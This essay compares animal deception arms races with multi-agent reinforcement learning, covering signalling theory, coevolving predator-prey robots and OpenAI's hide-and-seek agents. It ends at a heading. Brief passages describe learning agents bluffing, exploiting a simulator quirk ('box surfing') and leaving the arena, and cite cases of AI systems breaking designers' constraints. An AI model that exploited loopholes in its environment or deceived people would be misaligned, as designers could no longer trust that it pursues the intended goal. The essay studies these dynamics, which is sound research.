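# Deception and counter-strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning, compared with the predictions of animal arms races

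## What do theories of animal arms races predict, and how can trained agents test them?

Deception is widespread among animals. A cuckoo lays an egg that resembles those of the bird whose nest she uses, and the host raises the cuckoo's chick. A sentry bird gives a false alarm call and eats the food that the rest of the flock leaves behind. Biologists often explain such behaviour as part of an arms race, in which an adaptation on one side creates pressure for a counter-adaptation on the other. As cuckoo eggs come to look more like host eggs, hosts come to inspect eggs more closely, which in turn favours cuckoo eggs that are even harder to tell apart from the host's.

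Something similar happens in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. What one agent learns changes what the others need to learn. Such agents have learned to hide, to bluff at cards and to exploit one another's weaknesses, mostly without being instructed to. The resemblance to animals may be shallow, but it is still worth examining because biologists seldom see more than the latest stage of an arms race, whereas a researcher who trains agents can save every stage, play old versions against new ones, and rerun the whole history with one thing changed.

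### How an arms race runs, and how it ends

The zoologists Dawkins and Krebs (1979) gave the standard account of animal arms races in *Arms races between and within species*. A change in one lineage, such as faster predators, alters which prey survive. The prey lineage then changes, which alters which predators get enough to eat. If this feedback continues, the result is unstable escalation. They sorted races by whether the parties belong to one species or two, and by whether they compete at the same task (males fighting over females) or at opposite tasks (a parasite disguising its egg and a host trying to detect it). They thought races between different species at the same task were unlikely to matter much, because competing species tend to develop different habits instead of escalating.

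Both distinctions also apply to machines. Robots that chase and robots that flee have opposite tasks, while a poker program that plays against a copy of itself has the same task as its opponent and, in effect, belongs to the same species. Dawkins and Krebs also identified a harder case, in which queen and worker ants share a gene pool but conflict over how much to invest in which relatives. The counterpart among agents is a single network that plays both liar and detector, so improving it in one role changes parameters that it also uses in the other.

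Cuckoos and their hosts are the usual example of escalation. *Evolutionary Conflict* (Queller and Strassmann, 2018) describes how cuckoos lay eggs similar to the host's, and hosts reject eggs that look wrong. Yet the same hosts are very bad at spotting a foreign nestling, and feed it. Dawkins and Krebs proposed the arms-race idea partly to explain this contrast. A pair of species can evidently escalate on one trait but not another, so anyone looking for escalation has to specify which ability they mean.

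They described four possible outcomes of a race. One lineage may drive the other to extinction. One may reach an optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a mutual local optimum, where neither gains from a small change, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Or the two sides may cycle continuously without reaching a stable end.

That list covers nearly everything two adapting parties could do. If two robots keep improving, the race is still on; if they stop, they have found an optimum; if they return to earlier strategies, they are cycling. An account that fits all of these results gains no support from any of them. Dawkins and Krebs did not suggest that most evolutionary change comes from arms races, but testing the idea still requires a statement of which outcome should follow from which circumstances.

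*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three courses of coevolution by how the traits of the two parties decide an encounter. The Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's story has to run fast to stay in the same place, and biologists use her name for evolution that never stops because the enemy keeps evolving too. Here, *x* is the trait of the exploiter, such as a predator or parasite, and *y* is the trait of its victim.

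- Escalation follows when the outcome depends on the difference *x* − *y* along a single scale. If the faster runner wins, more speed always helps, and selection pushes both sides the same way.
- Fluctuation follows when the outcome depends on a match between *x* and *y*. A parasite that infects only hosts of a corresponding type does well while that type is common. Rare hosts escape, multiply, become common, and meet parasites that match them. No type is best in general.
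- A chase follows when the traits have many dimensions. The exploiter gains by closing the distance to the victim, the victim gains by widening it in any direction available, and the pair may wander for a long time without either piling up strength or coming back to where it began.

Whether an arms race keeps escalating also depends on how long it has run and on what each side gives up to improve. Brockhurst and colleagues review experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. In a nutrient-rich liquid, the bacteria at first became more and more resistant and the virus more and more infective. After a prolonged period the escalation stopped, and different types of bacteria and virus began to replace one another with no further rise in overall resistance or infectivity, probably because more resistance would have reduced the bacteria's fitness too much.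 In soil, where nutrients are poor and resistance reduces fitness more from the start, the types replaced one another in this way from the beginning. Escalation in a training run may therefore mean only that the run was short, or that the agents gave up little to gain skill.

The textbook case of cycling is the side-blotched lizard of western North America, whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males are aggressive, hold large territories and take females from blue-throated males. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely and keep off yellow-throated males. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings in the orange-throated males' territories, which are too large for one male to watch. Each type beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, so when one type becomes common, the type that beats it can spread. Strategies related in this way are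 called non-transitive. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described the lizards' cycle in 1996, and Queller and Strassmann count it among only a few on record in nature. Such cycles may be rare, or they may seldom be recorded because an observer must wait many generations to see one.

### Signals as manipulation

Much animal deception works through signals, which researchers long tended to treat as a cooperative exchange of information. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, trace the change of view to a 1978 paper by Dawkins and Krebs. It argued that natural selection favours behaviour that helps the animal performing it, so a signal should exist because it makes the receiver do something useful to the signaller, whether or not the signal is true. The ethologist Robert Hinde replied that this was an attack on a straw man. He said his colleagues had been most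 interested in animals torn between attack and retreat, which cannot signal their next move because they cannot predict it themselves.

In a second treatment, *Animal signals*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) gave the receiver an active part. They say an animal "mind-reads" when it uses telltale signs to predict what another will do, without implying anything about beliefs. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, retells their argument with two dogs. A dog must bare its teeth before it bites, so an opponent that flees at the sight of bared teeth avoids injury. Once opponents react this way, a dog with neither the strength nor the wish to fight can drive them off by baring its teeth. The sensitivity that protected the receiver now gives the bluffer what Krebs and Dawkins call "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Selection then favours receivers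 that are harder to impress and signallers that are more impressive.

They therefore predicted that signals should grow more extravagant when the interests of signaller and receiver conflict. A threat that began as bared teeth, for example, should come to include growling, bristling and staring. When their interests coincide, receivers want to hear the message and signallers want to save energy, so signals should shrink to what they called "conspiratorial whispers".

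The part of the argument about extravagance has not fared well. Noble tested it with a simple game in which chance sets a hidden state to high or low. The signaller sees the state and decides whether to signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and decides whether to respond. Signalling and responding each carry a fitness penalty. A response in the high state also changes the signaller's fitness by *P*<sub>S</sub> and the receiver's by *P*<sub>R</sub>, and their interests conflict when these effects have opposite signs. In his models, signalling evolved only where it benefited both parties, signallers used the signal with the smallest or second smallest penalty, and races towards signals with larger penalties never started. A richer simulation with graded signals did produce smaller penalties as the two parties' interests converged, so he regarded a modified version of the argument as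 sound. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, adds examples from nature that fit the original argument poorly. Poisonous animals have little conflict with the predators they warn off, yet their warning colours are gaudy. Many threat displays between rivals, where conflict seems sharpest, take almost no effort to perform.

It is therefore safer to look for agents getting better at deceiving and at resisting deception than for signals becoming more costly. Noble's result also raises the possibility that neither honest nor deceptive communication evolves under pure conflict, because receivers stop responding to signals.

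### What counts as deception

According to Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Bond and Robinson (1988) defined deception in *The evolution of deception* as false communication that benefits the communicator. Searcy and Nowicki give a more careful definition, in which deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not true. Y means X if signallers usually produce Y when X is true and receivers respond accordingly. The requirement that the signaller benefit distinguishes deception from error, since a bird that mistakes a falling branch for a hawk and calls misinforms its flock without gaining from it.

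Biologists call this functional deception because only the effects matter. Other definitions require an intention to produce a false belief. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues applied such a definition to AI systems. Under their definition, the deceiver must intentionally cause another agent to believe something false that the deceiver does not itself believe. The researchers judge belief and intention from how an agent would behave in different circumstances, so the test is difficult but doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

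The functional definition is better for comparing agents with animals. Searcy and Nowicki point out that a false alarm does the receiver the same harm, and brings the signaller the same benefit, whether or not either has a mental life. Those harms and benefits drive an arms race. The definition also applies equally to a robot with a few dozen connections and a language model with billions. Under this definition, an untrained agent that emits signals at random cannot deceive anyone, because its signals do not yet mean anything; deception requires signals that are true often enough for receivers to act on them. The definition also classes an act as deceptive even when the receiver knows the odds. Hurd describes birds in whose flocks about half of all alarm calls are false, and suggests that a listener who flees may be responding sensibly to a fifty per cent chance of a predator. Such a bird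 is not fooled, and neither is a poker player who calls a large bet knowing that some large bets come from weak hands. Hurd wanted to call such signals ambiguous instead of deceptive, and he has a point for a population that has settled into a stable pattern. While a contest is still changing, however, receivers do not yet know the odds and can be wrong on average as well as in a single case.

Withheld information is a disputed case. The psychologist Marc Hauser would count silence as deception if an animal usually calls in that situation and gains by not calling. Searcy and Nowicki disagree. Suppose an animal calls when it finds more food than it can eat and stays silent when it finds less. Its calls remain perfectly reliable; listeners would like to know more, but nobody has told them anything false. The distinction matters more for agents than for animals, because keeping quiet is much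 easier to learn than saying something untrue that others will act on. Four behaviours that writers on AI often lump together as deception need names of their own:

- Concealment is the withholding of information. In Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the rank of each other's pieces, a player conceals by moving a strong piece just as she would move a weak one.
- A bluff is a signal of strength given by a weak player, such as a large bet on a poor hand.
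- A false message is an untrue statement in whatever words or symbols the players use to talk, such as a promise of support from an ally who is about to attack. When messages cost nothing to send and bind nobody, game theorists speak of cheap talk.
- Exploitation of a weakness means steering an opponent into situations that it handles badly, like an odd position on a Go board that a strong program misjudges. No false information need pass between the players.

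Bluffs and false messages are functional deception when they work. Concealment is functional deception only if silence has come to carry a meaning and that meaning is false. Exploitation usually is not functional deception, although it can benefit the agent just as much.

### Learning agents, games and equilibria

An agent in reinforcement learning observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that the designer has tied to success. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes: given an observation, the network assigns a probability to every available action. Learning consists of adjusting the network so that expected reward rises. In the common formulation the quantity to maximise is

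E[*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>3</sub> + …],

where *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t*, E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring, and γ is a number, typically a little below 1, that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Many methods work roughly as follows. The agent plays a large number of rounds, the program compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had estimated beforehand, and it raises the probability of actions that did better than the estimate. Nobody has to tell a poker agent to bluff. If betting on a certain kind of weak hand wins more chips than folding it, the agent bets on such hands more often.

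Training resembles an arms race when an agent's opponents learn too. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against others that learn at the same time. A counter-strategy is a learned behaviour that works because of what the opponent currently does, so it can stop working as soon as the opponent changes. Li and colleagues list this problem, called non-stationarity, among the inherent difficulties of learning in games, along with non-transitivity.

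The scope for deception depends on how much the players' interests overlap. In a zero-sum game, such as Go, Stratego or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide. In Diplomacy, the best-known example, seven players negotiate alliances that they all need but can break. Animals mostly live in mixed-motive games. Even two stags that want the same territory share an interest in avoiding a fight that would injure both, and Hurd argues that this overlap allows threats that take little effort to carry information. Two-player poker has no such overlap, which is a reason for caution when using poker agents as stand-ins for animals.

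Game theorists describe the resting points of such contests with the notion of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors no single move will do, because any predictable player loses. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, a choice at random with fixed probabilities, in this case one third for each move. Biologists use a stricter idea. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define an evolutionarily stable strategy as one such that, if everyone in a population adopts it, no mutant strategy can do better. In contests between evenly placed rivals they expected it to be mixed as a rule. In symbols, let *E*(A, B) be the payoff to a player using A against a player using B. The usual formal version says that S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T,

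*E*(S, S) > *E*(T, S), or else *E*(S, S) = *E*(T, S) and *E*(S, T) > *E*(T, T).

The first condition means that a rare mutant does worse than the residents. The second applies when a mutant does as well against residents as they do against each other. Residents must then do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time is a Nash equilibrium but is not evolutionarily stable. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a mutant that always plays rock averages 0 against a population playing this mixture, the same as everyone else. Evolutionary stability would then require the mixture to do better against rock than rock does against itself, but both average 0. If rock becomes too common, paper spreads first and then scissors, so the population does not return directly to the even mixture. Agents that learn in such a game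 can circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

Some biologists doubt that equilibria are the right thing to look for. Game theory limits each player to a short list of strategies and assumes that players know everything relevant about their environment. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) suspect that real evolution is out of equilibrium much of the time, and that the strategies observed in animals are therefore temporary stages in an arms race. A field biologist who studies a population for a few seasons can hardly tell a temporary strategy from a stable one. With trained agents, researchers can continue the training and check whether the strategy persists.

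### Five predictions and what would count against them

Biologists can roughly reconstruct past stages of an arms race with time-shift experiments, which set organisms from one period against opponents from another. The water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that parasitises it are preserved in layers of sediment, and Queller and Strassmann report that researchers inferred cycling from tests on samples of different ages. The same test is routine for trained agents. An experimenter can save a deceiver and a detector at regular stages of training, then play every saved deceiver against every saved detector. She can also repeat the training from other random starting points, change the payoffs, hold one side fixed, or read the hidden cards that a bluffing agent held. Training adjusts a network by calculation rather than by natural selection, which limits what anyone can infer about animals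 from the results, but both processes share the logic of move and countermove.

Escalation should occur where a contest depends on who has more of some ability and both sides have the resources to increase it. Deceivers should then get better at deceiving and detectors at resisting, so in the table of saved agents, a late detector should beat early deceivers as well as current ones. Progress is global if it holds against all possible opponents and local if it holds only against current ones. The prediction fails if late agents keep losing to early ones, or if one side improves while the other does not. It also fails if a detector improves just as much and as quickly against a deceiver that never changes, because Queller and Strassmann define an arms race as reciprocal adaptation that goes faster specifically because of the conflict. The table alone can't show this, so testing for it requires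 a second training run with the opponent held fixed.

*Cycling.* Old strategies should return where success depends on matching the opponent, or where strategies beat one another in a circle. In the table, an agent would then do well against opponents from its own period and badly against some from the distant past, though it may do well again against still older ones. Change alone is not evidence of cycling, because a chase through many dimensions also produces new strategies endlessly. It would count against the prediction if the saved agents ranked in a single order from weak to strong, or if play in a clearly circular game settled on a fixed mixture of strategies and stayed there without the designer's intervention. Such intervention has to be ruled out because many training methods include features meant to suppress cycles.

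*Limited, stable deception.* Deceptive signals should persist at a limited rate among mostly reliable ones. Hurd compares this to a city where 5 per cent of twenty-dollar notes are forged, and people go on accepting them but treat each as worth nineteen dollars. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal honest on average when receivers do better by heeding it than by ignoring it. If a fraction *d* of signals is false, and responding to a true one gains *b* while responding to a false one loses *c*, this condition holds as long as (1 − *d*)*b* > *dc*, that is, as long as *d* < *b*/(*b* + *c*). The rate of deception should therefore have a ceiling that depends on the stakes, and the ceiling can be high. When a true alarm saves a life and a false one wastes a mouthful of food, *b* is far larger than *c* and most alarms could be false, which fits the birds whose alarms are false half the time. Formal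 models of stable bluffing also derive the rate itself. Three results would count against the prediction: deception dying out altogether while it still benefits signallers, deception growing until receivers ignore the signal for good, or its rate staying the same when an experimenter changes the payoffs.

Human voices show what such a balance can look like. In *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, Pisanski and Reby (2021) recorded men and women trying to sound larger or smaller than they were, and asked listeners to judge their heights. Listeners judged men to be 3.4 centimetres taller on average when they exaggerated their size. But their estimates still tracked the men's real heights about as closely in exaggerated voices (a correlation of 0.48) as in honest ones (0.44). Listeners asked whether a voice was natural, inflated or deflated were right 51 per cent of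 the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. A separate group who made that judgement before estimating height were misled by only about half as much. Pisanski and Reby take this as evidence of an unremitting arms race, but the study covers a single point in time, and its results are equally compatible with a contest that reached a stable balance long ago.

Dawkins and Krebs expected a lineage under strong selection to out-evolve one under weak selection. They called this the life-dinner principle because prey that loses a chase loses its life, while the predator loses only its dinner. For trained agents, the strength of selection corresponds to how much reward depends on the contest and how often each side's network is updated. Researchers can set both, so they can easily test the prediction by giving one side more at stake, keeping everything else equal, and checking whether that side wins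 more. The principle would be in doubt if it did not, or if the side with the simpler task had the advantage regardless of the stakes. It is also in tension with escalation. Brockhurst and colleagues note that sustained coevolution needs roughly equal pressure on both parties, so a strong imbalance should produce a winner and a short race.

*Joint growth of deception and mind-reading.* If attending to others' behaviour is what exposes an animal to manipulation, better mind-reading should lead to better deception, and vice versa. In trained agents, mind-reading can be measured as accuracy in predicting an opponent's next move or hidden information. A more ambitious measure is theory-of-mind level, the number of layers deep an agent reasons about what its opponent believes about it. This is the hardest of the five predictions to refute, because Krebs and Dawkins called mind-reading a common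 precondition of manipulation, not a necessary one, so a single agent that deceives without modelling others is no counterexample. Testing the prediction requires changing how well receivers can predict their opponents. Deception should become less elaborate when they predict less well, for instance because their memory of earlier moves has been removed, and more elaborate when they predict better. If deceivers are equally sophisticated in both conditions, or if receivers hold their own by ignoring signals, then the two abilities don't depend on each other, and this part of arms-race theory loses its support in trained agents.

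## Do agents trained against each other keep getting better?

If an arms race escalates, later agents should be better than earlier ones. Win rates against the current opponent are not a reliable measure of this when both sides are learning. Suppose a robot predator catches its prey in half of all chases at both the start and the end of training. Both robots may have improved greatly, or neither may have improved. If the predator's success rate rises to 70 per cent, the predator may have become better or the prey may have become worse. In the most extreme case, an agent plays against a copy of itself. Its average win rate in a game without draws is always one half, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other.

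### Measuring progress against a changing opponent

Researchers address this with time-shift tests, which match saved agents against opponents from other periods of training. Let *p*(*i*, *j*) be the share of contests that the predator saved at generation *i* wins against the prey saved at generation *j*. Training measures only *p*(*t*, *t*), the result between contemporaries. In the 1990s Cliff and Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations, which measures *p*(*t*, *j*) for every *j* < *t*. They called the results CIAO data, for "Current Individual vs. Ancestral Opponents".

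Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, used a wider test that includes opponents from the future. In their master tournament, the best individual of each generation meets the best opponent of every generation in the run. With *T* generations, the score of the predator from generation *t* is

*M*(*t*) = [*p*(*t*, 1) + *p*(*t*, 2) + … + *p*(*t*, *T*)] / *T*.

If the faster runner always wins and both sides gain speed at the same rate, *p*(*t*, *t*) stays flat while *M*(*t*) climbs, because each new predator can catch more of the prey in the collection. If the two sides cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, *M*(*t*) stays flat too. Opponents from later generations make the test harder, since an agent cannot have learned their particular weaknesses.

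The master tournament takes a lot of computing, because a run of 100 generations already produces 10,000 pairings of predator and prey. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, found this impractical for their duelling robots, where comparing two strategies took 288 games. They used a dominance tournament, which needs less computing. In it, a new champion counts as an advance only if it beats every champion that counted as an advance before. Strategies that beat each other in a circle therefore can't keep counting as advances. If paper has beaten rock, for example, scissors would have to beat both, but it loses to rock.

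The other drawback is that all the opponents come from the same run. If the prey in that run never discovered a particular escape tactic, the tournament won't show that the predators can't counter it. A better test of global progress uses opponents from separate runs.

### Predators and prey that went in circles

Nolfi and Floreano applied their tournament to two small wheeled Khepera robots. The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view. The prey had no camera but could drive twice as fast, at up to 160 millimetres a second. Both had infrared sensors that detected objects within 3 or 4 centimetres. They met in a square arena 47 centimetres across. The prey carried a black marker that stood out against the white walls, so the predator could see it anywhere in the arena when facing it. The predator scored a point if it touched the prey within 50 seconds; otherwise the prey scored a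 point.

The robots learned by artificial evolution, not reinforcement learning. A string of bits encoded the connection strengths of each robot's very small neural network. Each population had 100 individuals. In every generation, each individual met the best opponents of the ten preceding generations, the 20 highest scorers produced five offspring each, and mutation changed about 2 per cent of the bits. The researchers ran this process for 100 generations and repeated it ten times from different random starting points. Their figures come from simulation, but they also ran this basic experiment on physical robots and found no significant difference in performance or in how events unfolded, though noise in the real arena eliminated some fragile strategies.

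On average over the ten runs, scores in the master tournament did not rise. In the best run, both sides improved for a while and then suddenly got worse. Predators won about as often against prey from later generations as against prey from earlier ones, as one would expect if the generations had been shuffled.

The robots found good strategies but kept losing them. Predators alternated between chasing the prey and lying in wait for it, while prey alternated between staying still near a wall and driving around at speed. A predator that gives chase can catch prey that stays still, because it can approach unnoticed through gaps in the prey's sensor coverage, but it cannot catch moving prey, which is faster. Moving prey sooner or later comes close to a predator that lies in wait, so the prey's best response to that predator is to stay still, and then chasing works again. In the best run, the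 prey discovered fast driving at generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. Predators took up lying in wait at generation 10, dropped it after 28 generations, and returned to it at generation 57.

In most cases the prey switched first and the predators followed. The prey also found a compromise strategy of circling slowly until its infrared sensors detected the predator, then fleeing at speed. In principle this works against both kinds of predator, but the prey had no sensors towards the left and right rear, so it often noticed the predator too late. Because it could not improve this strategy further, it did better by switching to a different one.

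### What reduced the cycling

Nolfi and Floreano tried to stop the cycling with the "Hall of Fame", a technique that Rosin and Belew had proposed. The program archives the best individual of every generation and tests new individuals against opponents drawn at random from the whole archive, instead of from the last ten generations. A strategy that beats current prey but loses to earlier prey can then no longer spread. Scores in the master tournament rose steadily and came close to the maximum. The same kinds of strategy still appeared, but they lasted longer, so evolution could refine them.

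The researchers then matched robots bred with the archive against robots bred without it. The archive robots were harder to beat, but by much less than their tournament scores had suggested. Those scores were inflated because the tournament tested robots against old opponents from their own run, as training with the archive had. Some of what the archive robots had learned was useless against other opponents.

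When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, it could see the predator coming. Both sides then improved over the generations even without the archive of past opponents, although the prey generally had the advantage. Adding the archive raised tournament scores further. Yet robots bred without the archive tended to beat those bred with it, though results varied a great deal between runs. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that as an archive fills up, beating the current opponent counts for less, which weakens the arms race. They also consider the method biologically implausible, because animals don't compete against their enemies' dead ancestors.

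The researchers also expected a richer environment to help. An ability such as avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a robot that lost it in a sudden change of strategy would be worse off. When they tested each robot in five arenas of different shapes, some with obstacles, some runs showed lasting improvement. On average, however, scores rose only slightly and only during the first 20 generations.

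To test for escalation, Nolfi and Floreano also ran a control experiment in which only one side evolved. They took the best prey from each experiment and evolved new predators against them from scratch, then evolved new prey against the best predators. In every experiment described so far, the newcomers reached top or nearly top performance. After 100 generations of coevolution, the best individuals were therefore no harder to beat than any other fixed target, provided their opponents could specialise against them.

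The result changed for predators when the researchers removed the cameras, put a lamp on each robot, gave both robots light sensors and placed 13 obstacles in the arena. Most prey learned to wait until the predator was about 10 centimetres away and then flee. In eight of ten attempts, new predators bred against one of these prey caught it less than 15 per cent of the time, because the first generations hardly ever caught it and so there were almost no successes to select for. Predators that had evolved together with the prey started with easy prey and met harder prey as they improved. They caught the best prey at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of ten runs. Prey bred from scratch against the best predator still learned to escape it.

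Nolfi and Floreano concluded that some contests may have no generally good strategy, only strategies that are good against particular opponents. The best a population can do in such a contest is adopt whatever beats its current opponent and be ready to change again, so cycling between strategies does not mean that the learning process has failed. They predicted that these conditions would favour individuals that can switch strategy within their own lifetime.

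### Filtering out gains that do not last

An archive contains only opponents that the run has already produced. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, therefore place historical progress (improvement against both earlier and current opponents) between local and global progress. Training against an archive rewards historical progress but may not lead to any global progress.

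Their remedy resembles a standard precaution in machine learning, testing a program on data it did not learn from. The algorithm works with 80 predators and 80 prey, which take turns evolving. On the predators' turn, it sorts the prey into ten groups by how well the various predators do against them and picks the strongest prey from each group. It also picks the ten predators that do best against these prey. For 100 generations, each chosen predator produces a mutated copy, which replaces its parent if it does at least as well against the ten prey. The algorithm then tests the ten evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey and keeps the best 80. A predator with a trick that works only against the ten training prey does badly against the other 70 and is removed.

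Simione and Nolfi ran this algorithm five times, for 150,000 generations each. They compared it with plain coevolution, in which all individuals evolve against all current opponents, with none held back for checking. A third version had the filter but did not select opponents for variety or give extra credit for doing well against strong ones. The robots, again simulated, were a larger type called marXbot and chased each other in an arena 3 metres square. Both had cameras with an all-round view and slowed down when they had recently spent a lot of energy.

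With the full algorithm, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, on a scale where 1 would mean an immediate catch. Prey from the last generation scored about 0.75 against contemporary predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. Scores between contemporaries stayed fairly stable throughout, so they did not reflect most of the improvement.

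Simione and Nolfi tested for global progress by matching agents from various generations against opponents from the last one, which the earlier agents could not have met. Predators showed significant gains up to about generation 80,000 and prey up to about 120,000. Progress then became hard to detect. Predators from generation 140,000 did significantly better than those from generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. With only five runs, the test could easily have missed small gains. Plain coevolution produced neither historical nor global progress. Only one of its 28 tests for global progress found a significant difference, which could well be chance.

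The final generations also competed against opponents from separate runs. Predators and prey evolved with the full algorithm did better against opponents from plain coevolution or the simplified version than against opponents from other runs of the full algorithm. This is stronger evidence than a tournament within one run, because the robots could not have benefited from the quirks of familiar opponents.

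Simione and Nolfi also measured the complexity of the robots' behavior by how much a robot changed its speed and direction from one moment to the next. Under the full algorithm, complexity rose significantly until about generation 90,000 and correlated closely with performance, while under plain coevolution it did not rise. They report that the best robots disoriented their opponents by moving irregularly. Such movement conceals where the robot will go next, but it does not give the opponent false information.

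These results are good evidence that two populations can drive each other to improve for a very long time, but they may need a lot of help. Without the filter, the same robots in the same arena made no lasting progress in 150,000 generations. The researchers also adjusted the robots' top speeds so that neither side would always win, and nobody makes such adjustments in nature. The filter is more biologically plausible than an archive because it uses only opponents alive at the time. Something like it might occur where animals adapt to a local group of enemies and their descendants then face the rest of the enemy species.

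Simione and Nolfi repeated the comparison with a cylinder in the middle of the arena that the prey could hide behind. It made no difference, as both versions with the filter again produced lasting progress and plain coevolution did not. This does not quite contradict the earlier result with five arenas, since one cylinder adds much less variety than a change of arena. More recently, *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods on a predator-prey task and found that all four led to global progress in the long term. The methods differed in how fast they progressed and how often they slipped back. The best was called Generalist, the same name Simione and Nolfi had given their method. Lasting progress thus seems less exceptional than it did in 1998, although it still depends heavily on how the experimenter chooses the opponents.

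### The six phases of hide-and-seek

The best-known case of apparent escalation among learning agents is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train agents to play it, on a much larger scale than any of the robot experiments. An "autocurriculum", a term they took from Leibo and colleagues, is the series of new tasks that competing agents create for one another.

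One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them, and lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. For the first 40 per cent of each game the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At every step after that, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp. All hiders and seekers normally share one network, which matches the harder case that Dawkins and Krebs raised, in which opponents share a gene pool. Agents with separate networks went through the same phases but needed more games.

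Baker and colleagues distinguish six phases. The totals below add up the intervals they give.

| Phase | What is new | Total games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early training |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and shelter inside | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building | About 110 million |
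| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box by way of a locked ramp and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | No figure given |

This looks very much like the textbook sequence of adaptation and counter-adaptation. Seekers have little use for ramps until there are shelters to climb into, and hiders have no reason to remove the ramps until seekers use them. Seekers needed about 75 million games to learn to counter shelters, whereas hiders needed about 10 million to learn to counter ramps.

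The published curves average three training runs from different random starting points, which is few for a claim that the phases always come in this order. Variants of the game give the claim some support. In a simpler arena with a single fixed room, agents could not lock ramps, so the hiders instead kept a ramp from the seekers by pulling it into the room before blocking the doors. The order was still chasing, shelters, ramps and ramp defence. The same four phases appeared when the researchers rewarded hiders for eating food in the middle of the arena, except that the hiders built their shelters around the food.

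The agents' progress depended heavily on the scale of training. The learning algorithm adjusts the network after each batch of ten-step stretches of play. With the standard batch of 64,000 stretches, agents took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Halving the batch made training slower but hardly changed the number of games needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, agents did not reach ramp defence within the number of games OpenAI had allotted. Training also used a second network, which estimated how much reward was still to come. This network normally received complete information about the arena, including objects the agents could not see. When the researchers removed this extra information but kept the amount of computation the same, no agent progressed beyond using ramps.

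Variety in the arena mattered just as much. Agents went through all six phases with random walls, even when each side had only one agent and the number and shapes of the boxes were fixed. They went through four phases without walls when team sizes and boxes still varied, but only two without walls when each side had one agent. In that last case, the hiders ran away holding boxes in front of them as shields. Variety evidently does not always help, since the original arena with five variants had only a weak effect on Nolfi and Floreano's robots, and the obstacle had none on Simione and Nolfi's. The walls in hide-and-seek may have helped because they give hiders something to build against, which makes the first shelters easier to discover.

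When an arms race between agents stops, the cause may be too little computing power or too simple an environment. If Baker and colleagues had done only their smaller runs, they might have concluded that building shelters or using ramps was the final stable strategy.

### Riding on boxes

The fifth phase surprised the researchers, who had believed that nothing could follow ramp defence. It depends on an oddity of the simulator, which lets an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it isn't standing on the ground. If an agent stands on a box and grabs it, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate couldn't do this, because she would have to push against the floor. Seekers learned to climb a locked ramp at the edge of the arena, step onto a box they had placed beside it, and glide across the arena to the shelter, which the researchers call "box surfing".

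OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. Agents found other odd strategies too, such as hiders leaving the arena behind a shield of boxes. Baker and colleagues added a large penalty for straying too far from the play area. Such discoveries are common wherever programs learn by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, including programs that broke constraints their designers had taken for granted.

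Box surfing is a legitimate strategy for the agents to learn, since evolution also uses whatever the physical world allows. But two of the six phases depend on a single rule in the simulator, so the length of the race is at least partly a result of how the simulator was built. If its designers had tied movement to contact with the ground, the race would probably have ended with ramp defence, and the experiment would count as an example of a short race that the hiders won.

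### Whether the later hiders and seekers were better

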